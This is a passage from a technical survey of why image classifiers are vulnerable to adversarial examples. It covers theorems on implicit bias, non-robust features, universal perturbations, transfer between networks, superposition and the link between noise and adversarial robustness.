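A second classifier's weight vector is the sum of the positive class's centres minus the sum of the negative class's. Scaled to give +1 at the positive centres and −1 at the negative ones, this vector has length 0.1, so the boundary is only 10 from every centre. The attack moves an input by 1 along each of the 100 centre directions, away from the positive centres and towards the negative ones. An input that starts at a positive centre keeps 99% of its component in that direction, but the other 99 changes exactly cancel what remains, since 99 − 49 − 50 = 0. No other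 flat boundary can stay further than 10 from all the centres.

This classifier would pass any ordinary test. Suppose each input is a centre plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The noise is about as long as the centre, but its standard deviation along the weight vector is only 1, so the boundary is ten standard deviations away and the classifier makes almost no errors. Adding more random noise with a length of 400 still causes errors on fewer than 1% of inputs, but a perturbation of about 10 along the gradient fools the classifier.

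A ReLU network can represent both kinds of classifier. The table compares three networks that all give the correct output, +1 or −1, at every centre. Weight size is the smallest value of ½‖θ‖² that can be reached by rescaling each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights without changing the network's output.

| Network | Weight size | Perturbation needed at a centre |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per class, which sums that class's centres | 0.14 | 10 |
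| One neuron per centre, no threshold | 1 | 14 |
| One neuron per centre, active only more than halfway to it | 100 | at least 50 |

In this comparison, networks with smaller weights are less robust. The third network is robust because only one neuron is active near any centre, and a small perturbation cannot switch on the others. To stay off, each neuron needs a bias of −1, a constant that it adds to its total. The bias is large compared with the neuron's weight vector, which has a length of only 0.02 because the inputs are so long. Without the biases, the other neurons all sit exactly at the point where they begin to respond, so an attacker can switch on 50 of them at once.

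### Theorems about trained networks

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) introduces a general theorem with a comparison like the one between the last two networks. The theorem applies to training inputs of length √d that are nearly at right angles to one another. For such inputs, there is a network that tolerates perturbations of length proportional to √d. But if each class has a substantial share of the examples, every network that satisfies the first-order conditions above misclassifies all m training examples after a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/m).

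The theorem holds for any number of hidden neurons. The same perturbation, added for one class and subtracted for the other, fools the network on every training example. It depends only on the training data, so it also fools every other network that training could converge to. This suggests one reason adversarial examples transfer between networks, although Szegedy and colleagues saw transfer even between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

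The proof requires fewer training examples than the number of input dimensions, d (for random inputs, no more than roughly √d). Vardi and colleagues therefore tested larger datasets, with up to d^1.5 random inputs for d between 100 and 1,000, and trained until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. At least 92% of the examples had outputs within 10% of the smallest, and the same perturbation, much shorter than √d, changed the network's answer on all of these. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. However, the labels were random, so the data contained no pattern that could have generalised to new inputs.

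Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, closed that gap with clustered data like those in the example, showing that the implicit bias that prevents overfitting on such data also makes the network fragile. Their theorem requires at least k(ln d)² training examples for k clusters in d dimensions, or about 8,500 for 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions. With that much data, the network that training approaches in the limit classifies new inputs almost perfectly, however many neurons it has. But it misclassifies almost all of them after a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/k), even though another network exists that tolerates perturbations of length √d/8.

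Frei and colleagues prove that the trained network, like the averaging classifier, remains sensitive to all k cluster directions near every input. Each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs from many clusters, so a perturbation that combines all the cluster directions affects every neuron. They contrast the network with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. When the clusters are tight, this rule is as accurate as the network, but only a perturbation of size proportional to √d can fool it.

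### Feature averaging

The theorems of Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues describe the limit of infinitely long training, which real training never reaches. In *Feature Averaging* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues instead studied gradient descent over a finite number of steps. They trained only the first layer of a ReLU network, starting from very small weights, on clusters with exactly orthogonal centres. All the neurons that count towards the positive class ended up with nearly the same weight vector, an almost even average of the positive centres. The same happened for the negative class, with the negative centres. Min and Vidal had conjectured in 2024 that training would lead to this solution.

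The theorem assumes small initial weights, so although they help against leftover randomness, they do not prevent averaging. When the label has only two values, training does not push the network to tell the clusters of one class apart, because a neuron that responds to all of them reduces the loss as well as a set of specialised neurons would.

Li and colleagues then trained a network to predict each input's cluster instead of its class, and added up the probabilities of the clusters in each class to get a two-class answer. Gradient descent now aligned each neuron with a single cluster centre, and the resulting classifier tolerated perturbations of size proportional to √d. The finer labels do not guarantee this robustness, since Li and colleagues also constructed a network that predicts every cluster correctly but is as fragile as the averaging network. Gradient descent does not converge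 to that network, so in this case its implicit bias favours the robust solution.

In tests of this idea on real images, ResNet-18 networks were trained to separate odd from even digits on MNIST, and the first five classes from the last five on CIFAR-10. Networks that instead learned all ten classes, and whose outputs were then combined into two, withstood PGD attacks better.

Finer labels do not solve the problem, though. The ten-class CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested had no robust accuracy at the usual perturbation limit. In the cluster model, averaging over ten classes could not cause such fragility. With k clusters, the nearest-centre classifier tolerates perturbations √(k/2) times as large as the averaging classifier does, which is a factor of 7 for 100 clusters but only 2.2 for 10. If averaging is a major cause of fragility in real networks, it must involve many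 finer patterns within each class. Li and colleagues similarly conjecture that networks merge many local, meaningful patterns into one that separates the classes but is easy to disturb.

### When gradient descent does find a robust solution

Changing the neurons can have the same effect as changing the labels. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) studies clustered data and replaces ReLU with a polynomial version that raises positive totals to a power. It proves that when the cluster centres have length 1, gradient descent with infinitely small steps finds a classifier that tolerates perturbations of constant size, comparable to the distance between the clusters.

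Raising each neuron's output to a power can make a network harder to fool, as the worked example shows. A perturbation of length 14 could fool the network with one neuron per centre and no thresholds. If an attacker moves the input by b towards each of 50 wrong centres, squaring the outputs changes the gain from 50b to 50b², which is the squared length of that part of the perturbation. Spreading the change over many directions then gives no advantage, and the shortest successful perturbation rises to 71, the same as for the nearest-centre rule.

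A robust limit is useful only if training gets near it. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (March 2026) measured how fast gradient descent approaches its limit in the smallest possible case, a network with one input and two ReLU neurons, trained on two examples at −1 and +1. The best boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both examples. Once gradient descent has classified both correctly, it approaches this boundary from almost every starting point, but the remaining error shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t) after t steps.

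The boundary lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂), where the w's are the neurons' weights and the b's are their biases. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the initial weights, and the denominator grows like ln(t), where t is the number of training steps. With a standard initialisation, about 10% of successful runs end with a numerator whose absolute value is at least 1. For a numerator of 1, getting within 0.01 of the best boundary requires a denominator of 100, which takes more than 10⁴³ steps. Because the biases start at zero, the boundary begins in the ideal place, but early training pushes it away and it then moves back slowly.

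The convergence rate that Smorodinsky and colleagues call prohibitive is a problem mainly for the last few per cent. At their step size of 0.05, the denominator reaches 10 after only a few hundred thousand steps, and the boundary is then already 0.9 from the nearer example. Slow convergence therefore reduces robustness far less in this model than averaging does in the cluster example.

### How far the models are from real networks

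The theorems about trained networks require much stricter conditions than the worked example suggests. Li and colleagues assume that the input dimension grows at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters, which for 100 clusters means around 10²⁰ dimensions. The theorem of Frei and colleagues would cover the example only if the noise within each cluster were about 400 times smaller. Training probably produces averaging under looser conditions than the proofs require, because Li and colleagues also observed it in simulations with 10 clusters and 3,072 dimensions.

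A more serious limitation is that all the proofs about trained networks concern a single hidden layer, often with the output weights fixed. Real image networks have many layers, share weights across positions and rescale their signals during training. Bartlett and colleagues could extend their proof to several layers only for networks with random weights, and they left open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones.

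The data are simplified too. Pixel values are never negative, so raw photographs are far from being at right angles to each other, although subtracting the average image helps. The clusters in the simplified data also have reliable centres that a robust network could use without losing accuracy. In real images, some patterns that help identify a class may be non-robust features, which a small perturbation can reverse. A network that ignored them might make more mistakes on clean images.

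Adversarial training uses gradient descent on the same architectures and produces networks that are considerably harder to fool, so the theorems don't mean that gradient descent can only find fragile networks.

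## What structure do adversarial perturbations have that random noise lacks?

An adversarial perturbation carries information about the network under attack and often about its training data, whereas random noise is generated independently of both. This difference helps explain why a single perturbation can fool a network on most photographs, and why a perturbation made for one network often fools another.

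### Ten thousand weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, studied a model simple enough to work out by hand. Each input has a label, +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. If there are 10,000 weak features, each is normally distributed with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

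A single weak feature is almost useless by itself, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at 0.03 times the label but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01. The mean is now three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so a classifier that predicts the label from the average's sign is right 99.87% of the time. The table shows how changing the weak features affects this classifier.

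| Change to every weak feature | L2 norm of the change | Mean of the average, times the label | Standard deviation of the average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.03 | 0.010 | 99.87% |
| Shift of 0.06 against the label | 6 | −0.03 | 0.010 | 0.13% |
| Fresh noise, standard deviation 1 | about 100 | 0.03 | 0.014 | 98.3% |
| Fresh noise, standard deviation 2.1 | about 210 | 0.03 | 0.023 | 90% |

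The adversarial shift is tiny compared with the noise already in each feature, yet it reverses almost every answer because it gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the opposite class. A random noise vector 17 times as long does little harm. Random noise of any size cannot push accuracy below 50%, because it blurs the two classes without moving either towards the other.

The arithmetic is the same as for any linear classifier, but the model also accounts for the direction of the attack. That direction runs from the average of one class to the average of the other, so it is a property of the data. A classifier trained on a fresh sample would rely on the same weak features and fail under the same shift. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may be why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

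They also proved that high accuracy rules out robustness in this model. If a classifier has an error rate of δ, its accuracy under adversarial shifts of 0.06 is at most 19δ, so a classifier that is normally 99% accurate can be at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. For slightly more informative weak features (a mean of 0.04), they proved that ordinary training of a linear support vector machine produces the fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces the robust one.

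An ideal classifier would usually change its answer too, as in the model of two overlapping balls, because nearly all the evidence in the shifted input supports the other class. The attack counts as a success only if the original label is still correct.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for similar features in real images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, and call it useful if its product with the label, y·f(x), has a positive average over the data. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can stop that average from being positive by choosing the worst allowed perturbation for each image. Each weak feature in the model above is non-robust, because the shift changes this average from 0.03 to −0.03.

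Their main experiment tests whether non-robust features alone can teach a network to recognise real objects.

1. Train a ResNet-50 on ordinary images.
2. Pick a target class for every training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves each class to the next one on the list (so that every cat becomes a "deer").
3. Use 100 steps of PGD to find a small perturbation that makes the network answer with the target class. For CIFAR-10, the limit is an L2 norm of 0.5, or a root-mean-square change of about 2.3 brightness steps per value.
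4. Add the perturbation and label the result with the target class. To a person, almost every label now looks wrong.
5. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

They ran it on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's animal photographs into nine broad classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images | On Restricted ImageNet |
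|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, the object in a picture is unrelated to the picture's label, so only the perturbation connects the picture to its label. If random noise had replaced the perturbations, the new network could not have done better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network actually scored 63.3%, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real members of the target class.

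The fixed rule is a harder test. A network could fit these training images perfectly by learning to call every visible cat a deer, but it would then misclassify every real test image. An accuracy of 43.7% means the new network often relied on the perturbation even though it could have used a visible cue.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They generated training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network classified 85.40% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Changing only the training data also raised accuracy under attacks with an L2 norm of 0.25 from 4.49%, for an ordinary network, to 48.20%.

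*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (April 2026) extends the finding to medical images. Non-robust features may also cause errors without an attack. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' mistakes to non-robust features. The weak-feature model contains a few similar inputs. The average of the weak features indicates the wrong class for about one input in 740, and on those inputs the strong feature is still right 95% of the time.

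### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The mislabelled images might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-target version. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) goes further and argues that perturbations contain features people can identify, which would partly explain why a network can learn the correct classes from labels that look wrong. Such traces explain the fixed-rule result less convincingly, because there the faint features of a deer would have to compete with the clear features of a cat.

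Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Each step of his attack changed the image to move one ResNet-18's prediction towards the target class and ten others' predictions towards the correct class, so the perturbation had to exploit something peculiar to the attacked network. The table compares his method with PGD on CIFAR-10, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

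| Measure | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack reaches the target class on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Same perturbation reaches it on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Real test images classified correctly after training on perturbed images, fixed rule | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Real test images given the next class on the list instead | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on his images learned the visible but wrong association and called most cats "deer". The attack was almost as successful as PGD, so adversarial examples do not need to contain any feature that helps with real images. Even with PGD, the network in this replication followed the visible object more often than the perturbation. With L2 attacks the order was reversed (33.2% correct and 27.3% shifted), so the strength of the 2019 result depends on the attack.

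Nakkiran also constructed a task whose data have no fragile direction. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet-18 became fragile by memorising the wrong labels. It was still robust after a single pass through its 10,000 training examples, but once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of them, wrong labels included, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image.

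Ilyas and colleagues claim that useful non-robust features exist, so networks will remain vulnerable until training discourages their use. They accept that adversarial examples can also have other causes. Nakkiran's results are consistent with this claim and strengthen part of it, because the perturbations from which a new network learned nothing were also the ones that did not transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction between adversarial examples that use non-robust features and "adversarial bugs" that do not.

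### Are non-robust features useful outside supervised learning?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features help networks that learn without labels. They used ordinary supervised networks and adversarially trained ones to make robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10. They trained networks on each version in four ways: with labels, by matching different views of the same picture, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. They measured how much each network had learned about the classes with a linear classifier on top of it.

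In the worst of the four cases, robust features achieved 79.1% of the accuracy that the same method reached on ordinary images, and non-robust features achieved 30.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning and are not "truly useful".

That conclusion depends on what "useful" means. A pattern that predicts the label on new images is useful for classification, even if it is of little use to a network trained without labels. The test is also biased against faint patterns. When a large object fills the picture, training without labels does little to make a network encode a barely visible texture, whereas training with labels encourages this if the texture helps predict the label.

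Their check on the robust dataset is more damaging to the original claims. A supervised network trained on robust CIFAR-10 images kept only 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L-infinity limit of 4/255, and a network trained by matching views kept as little as 0.23%. Removing non-robust features from the data evidently leaves most of the vulnerability in place. Either the extraction is imperfect or, as Li and colleagues suggest, part of the problem lies in the networks.

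### One perturbation for most images

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm for building a universal perturbation, a single perturbation that fools a network on most images. The algorithm starts from zero and goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current perturbation fails to fool the network on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest change that would make it succeed, then shrinks the total if it exceeds the size limit.

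The perturbations, limited to 10 brightness steps per value, changed the answers of six ImageNet networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of new photographs. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from 500 training images worked on more than 30% of new photographs, although those images covered at most half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

In a comparison with noise on CaffeNet, an older network, a universal perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical image, changed 85% of the answers. Random vectors of the same length changed 10%. If the decision boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, a universal perturbation would have to be about as long as random noise must be to change an answer, roughly 20,000 by the square-root law.

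The boundaries must therefore face in related directions. To check this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest successful perturbation for each of many images and found the 100 directions that best summarised them. A random combination of those directions, again with a length of 2,000, changed the answers on 38% of new images, nearly four times the rate for a random vector drawn from all of the roughly 150,000 dimensions.

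### Transfer between networks

Universal perturbations also work across architectures. A perturbation computed for one of the six networks changed between 39.2% and 74.0% of the predictions made by each of the other five. The one computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53.6% of predictions on every other network.

If attacks transfer between networks because the networks share non-robust features, then architectures that learn more from the mislabelled images should also be easier to fool with attacks made for another network. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images mislabelled by a fixed rule and found that attacks on the original ResNet-50 transferred more often to the architectures that scored higher on real test images.

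Whether an attack transfers between networks seems to depend more on how they were trained than on their design. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between three supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), by contrast, reports that plain PGD attacks transferred well between adversarially trained classifiers, even those of different designs, but only weakly if either network was an ordinary one. This fits poorly with the idea that all ordinary networks learn much the same non-robust features. The high transfer rate in Nakkiran's PGD experiment was between networks of identical design, which may have more in common than the data alone would explain.

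### Directions that serve both accuracy and attack

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* also offers a reason why one pattern can fool a network on many images. Jetley and colleagues found that, along the curved directions that networks use to recognise images, a class score rose or fell in almost the same way for every CIFAR-10 image. A network that adds up such responses, each largely independent of the rest of the image, will react to the same pattern in almost any image.

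They confirmed that the networks rely on these directions by testing them on images with some components removed. In many cases, keeping only the components along a relatively small number of the most sensitive directions preserved most of the accuracy, while keeping the same number of insensitive directions did not. An attack restricted to the insensitive directions needed much larger perturbations.

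A defence that deletes the vulnerable directions should therefore reduce accuracy and still leave the network vulnerable along the remaining directions. Jetley and colleagues tested this by shrinking ImageNet photographs from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarging them again before an older network, AlexNet, classified them. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 55.80%, and perturbations that had fooled the network every time now changed its answer on only 32.75% of images. Doubling the perturbations' length raised this to 77.25%. Making them ten times their original length, still only about 2% of the length of the image, raised it to 97.65%.

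### How overlapping features add up

The feature account places the cause mainly in the data, while a newer explanation places it in how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with m dimensions can have only m directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more than m features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works well as long as few features are active at once.

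Suppose feature j has direction vⱼ, a vector of length 1, and activation aⱼ. When the network reads feature j from the layer, it gets

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over all the other features i.

The second part is interference. In a layer with 100 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1. Take a feature that overlaps by exactly that much, positively or negatively, with 1,000 others:

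- An ordinary input that fully activates ten of the others adds interference of about 0.1 × √10, or 0.3. The network can learn a threshold that ignores it.
- An attacker who changes all 1,000 by 0.02, each in the direction that helps, adds 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2, twice the strength of a fully active feature.
- Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically add about 0.06.

The attacker's advantage is again a square root, here √1,000 or about 32, but it now depends on the number of overlapping features as well as the number of pixels. The perturbation combines small amounts of many unrelated features, chosen only because they overlap with the target, so it looks meaningless.

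### Experiments on superposition

Gorton and Lewis began by testing this idea in very small networks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (August 2025). Each network was trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such a network represents more features when each one is rarely active, so Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features were active. They measured how much the reconstruction error increased when they added a perturbation 10% as long as the input.

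Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training as with it.

Gorton and Lewis had to rely on indirect evidence for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which is expected if those networks have less superposition. In the last group of layers, PGD images activated 351 dictionary features on average, compared with 126 for clean images.

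The count for FGSM images was 128, almost the same as for clean ones. If attacks generally worked by activating many interfering features, a one-step attack should noticeably raise the count too. Reconstruction error could also fall for reasons unrelated to superposition, perhaps because robust networks record less about each image. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that their results are also consistent with several causes.

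In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first released in October 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues designed a task in which every perturbed input has a known true label. The input lists several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then classifies it. Anyone can recompute the totals after an attack, so these adversarial examples are errors under the error-region definition.

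An attacker who wants to change a network's answer from A to B can alter the evidence for C, D and other classes that should not matter, because compression lets some of that evidence affect the scores for A and B. The best perturbation changes each input in proportion to the overlap between its class's direction and the difference between the directions of B and A. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent (PGD) closely matched this pattern, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This match is weak evidence, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the predicted pattern is the gradient of the difference between the two scores.

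In the control experiment, when the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Adding classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed steadily lowered robust accuracy.

The same task suggests that attacks may transfer between networks because the networks arrange their features similarly. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs for certain pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When all the classes were linked in a ring, so that inputs for neighbouring classes often occurred together, every network learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

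Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the final scores. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of all the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions, but that network was only 58.7% accurate on clean images. With 10 dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation was 0.16.

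Networks without a narrow layer showed the same trend. As a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Overlap between the class directions therefore explains little about the shape of an attack in the least compressed networks. Features in earlier layers may still interfere, but measuring this requires finding them first.

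Stevinson and colleagues state that their experiments show superposition to be sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary. A linear classifier for two classes can be vulnerable without it. Such a classifier reads a single direction, so it has no overlapping features to exploit, yet small perturbations fool it on handwritten digits.

### Where the two explanations differ

Both accounts predict that perturbations will look like noise to people and will often transfer between networks, so neither observation favours one account over the other. The accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, fragility is a property of the data, and any network that uses a non-robust feature is vulnerable through it. In the interference account, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its dimensions.

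The two accounts make different predictions about networks that learn the same features from the same data but arrange them differently. Attacks should still transfer between these networks if fragility belongs to the data, but mostly should not if it comes from interference, in which case one network should also learn very little from another's perturbations. Nakkiran's non-transferable examples fit the interference account, while ordinary PGD examples fit the feature account better. Gorton and Lewis try to explain both results by proposing that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, which a new network can then learn from. That works only if the two networks' features overlap in similar ways, so repeating the mislabelled-image experiment on networks with deliberately different arrangements would make it a sharper test.

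The accounts also differ on what robustness requires. In the weak-feature model, a robust classifier must discard information that predicts the label, so it loses accuracy however large it is and however much data it has. If interference is the cause, a network with enough dimensions could keep all its features and still be robust. Adding dimensions to the last layer alone is clearly not enough. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions there for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and the one that Zhang and colleagues tested still had no robust accuracy.

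## When does robustness to noise imply adversarial robustness?

If a classifier's decision boundary is flat, its error rate under Gaussian noise exactly determines the distance to the nearest error. This rule does not hold in general for curved boundaries, although many real networks come close to it. Any network can be given a guarantee of robustness, but only if its final answer is a majority vote over its predictions on many noisy copies of the input.

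### From an error rate to a distance

Ford and colleagues make the strongest case that the two kinds of robustness are closely linked. Suppose an image lies at distance D from a flat boundary, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so it moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. If μ is the share of noisy copies that cross the boundary, then

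D = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

In their example, a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1. Only 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. In three dimensions, the noise has a typical length of 0.17, which is shorter than the distance to the error, so the low error rate is unsurprising. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the typical length is 5.54. The classifier is still correct on 99% of random perturbations of that length, even though a perturbation 24 times shorter can cause an error if its direction is chosen deliberately.

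Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close to the original inputs as we should expect, given how often networks misclassify noisy inputs. The same formula shows how rare those errors would have to become before the nearest one was a useful distance away.

| Distance to the nearest error (σ = 0.1) | Error rate in noise | Average number of draws per error |
|---|---|---|
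| 0.23 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.31 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 3 in 10 million | 3.5 million |
| 1 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ |

No sampling test could confirm the error rate in the last row, because even at a billion noisy copies per second, the first error would take about four million years to appear on average. Real networks have far higher error rates. Even for a network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise, about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images had an error rate of at least 0.1% at σ = 0.1. If the boundary is flat, that rate means there is an error within a distance of 0.31 from the image.

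Stronger noise makes the test practical, since a flat boundary at distance 1 produces an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.43. But noise of that strength has a length of about 24 on a CIFAR-10 image. Inferring a distance of 1 from the error rate therefore assumes that the boundary stays flat that far from the image.

### What the isoperimetric inequality covers

One version of the argument needs no assumption about the boundary. If noise around an image lands in an error set of any shape with probability μ less than a half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This is the same expression as before, because a flat boundary keeps the errors as far as possible from the noisy copies for a given μ.

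The inequality limits the distance from a typical noisy copy to the nearest error, but the clean image can be much farther from one. For example, a classifier could err on every point more than 5.71 from a certain CIFAR-10 image and on no point closer than that. The length of noise with σ = 0.1 has a standard deviation of only 0.07 around 5.54, so about 1% of noisy copies are errors. A typical noisy copy is 0.17 from an error, which is within the limit of 0.23, while the clean image is 5.71 from one.

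The formula can also fail in the other direction. A tiny region of errors right beside the image would barely change the error rate in noise, because noise would almost never land in it. So neither a low nor a high error rate in noise establishes whether there is an error near the clean image. Whether we can infer anything about attacks on clean images from noise robustness depends on the shape of the boundary, which we have to measure.

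### How closely do networks follow the flat-boundary line?

Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained normally or with noise, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error, up to a distance of 1. If the boundary is flat, the distance to that error should be 2.33 times the noise level. Most results were close to this prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with its nearest errors farther away than predicted.

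This is better evidence for flatness than the noise tests of Sutton and colleagues, whose simpler attack probably overstated the distances.

The fit is looser for individual images. With noise of σ = 0.08, the network classified one ImageNet photograph of a panda as "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws, which predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong class found an error at 0.024, where the network classified the image as "indri" (a kind of lemur). If the boundary were flat and that close, the network would classify 38% of the noisy copies as "indri". Unless it did, the boundary with "indri" must be curved, which could not be inferred from the poodle errors.

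Ford and colleagues also compared five networks with the isoperimetric limit, running 200 steps of PGD from each of 1,000 noisy copies per image. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error found was close to the maximum the limit allows. Errors could be much further from the noisy copies only if the networks made fewer errors. If PGD missed some closer errors, the networks have a little more room for improvement than the comparison suggests.

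The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was the clear exception. It resists changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, but it did worse than an ordinary network under most kinds of noise.

| Random change to MNIST digits | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, strength 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
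| Gaussian noise limited to the 100 main directions of the data | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random shifts of pixel positions | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The likely cause is rounding, which works only on nearly black-and-white pictures. Suppose a network rounds every pixel to black or white, with the cut-off at 0.5. A change of 0.3 cannot push a black or white pixel across the cut-off, so the attack fails. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of the pixels across, or roughly 37 of 784, and rounding then flips each of them from black to white or from white to black. The network's decision boundary is far from flat because it depends on a separate cut-off for each pixel.

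This exception matters because Ford and colleagues recommend testing proposed defences on noise as an easy check. Several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing, had appeared to work only because they deprived attackers of useful gradients. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so this check would have cast doubt on them early. It would also have cast doubt on the MNIST network, even though that network did resist the kind of attack it was designed to withstand.

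### Where do the noise errors come from?

Ilyas and colleagues accept that networks' errors in noise are linked to their vulnerability to attack, but object that this leaves the errors in noise unexplained. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) adds that these errors can be a sign of useful non-robust features. Most researchers had treated them as a defect that would disappear as models improved.

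I find the objection fair as far as causes go, though it leaves the geometry untouched.

 A network with a flat boundary and a 1% error rate in noise has an error nearby, whatever produced those errors.

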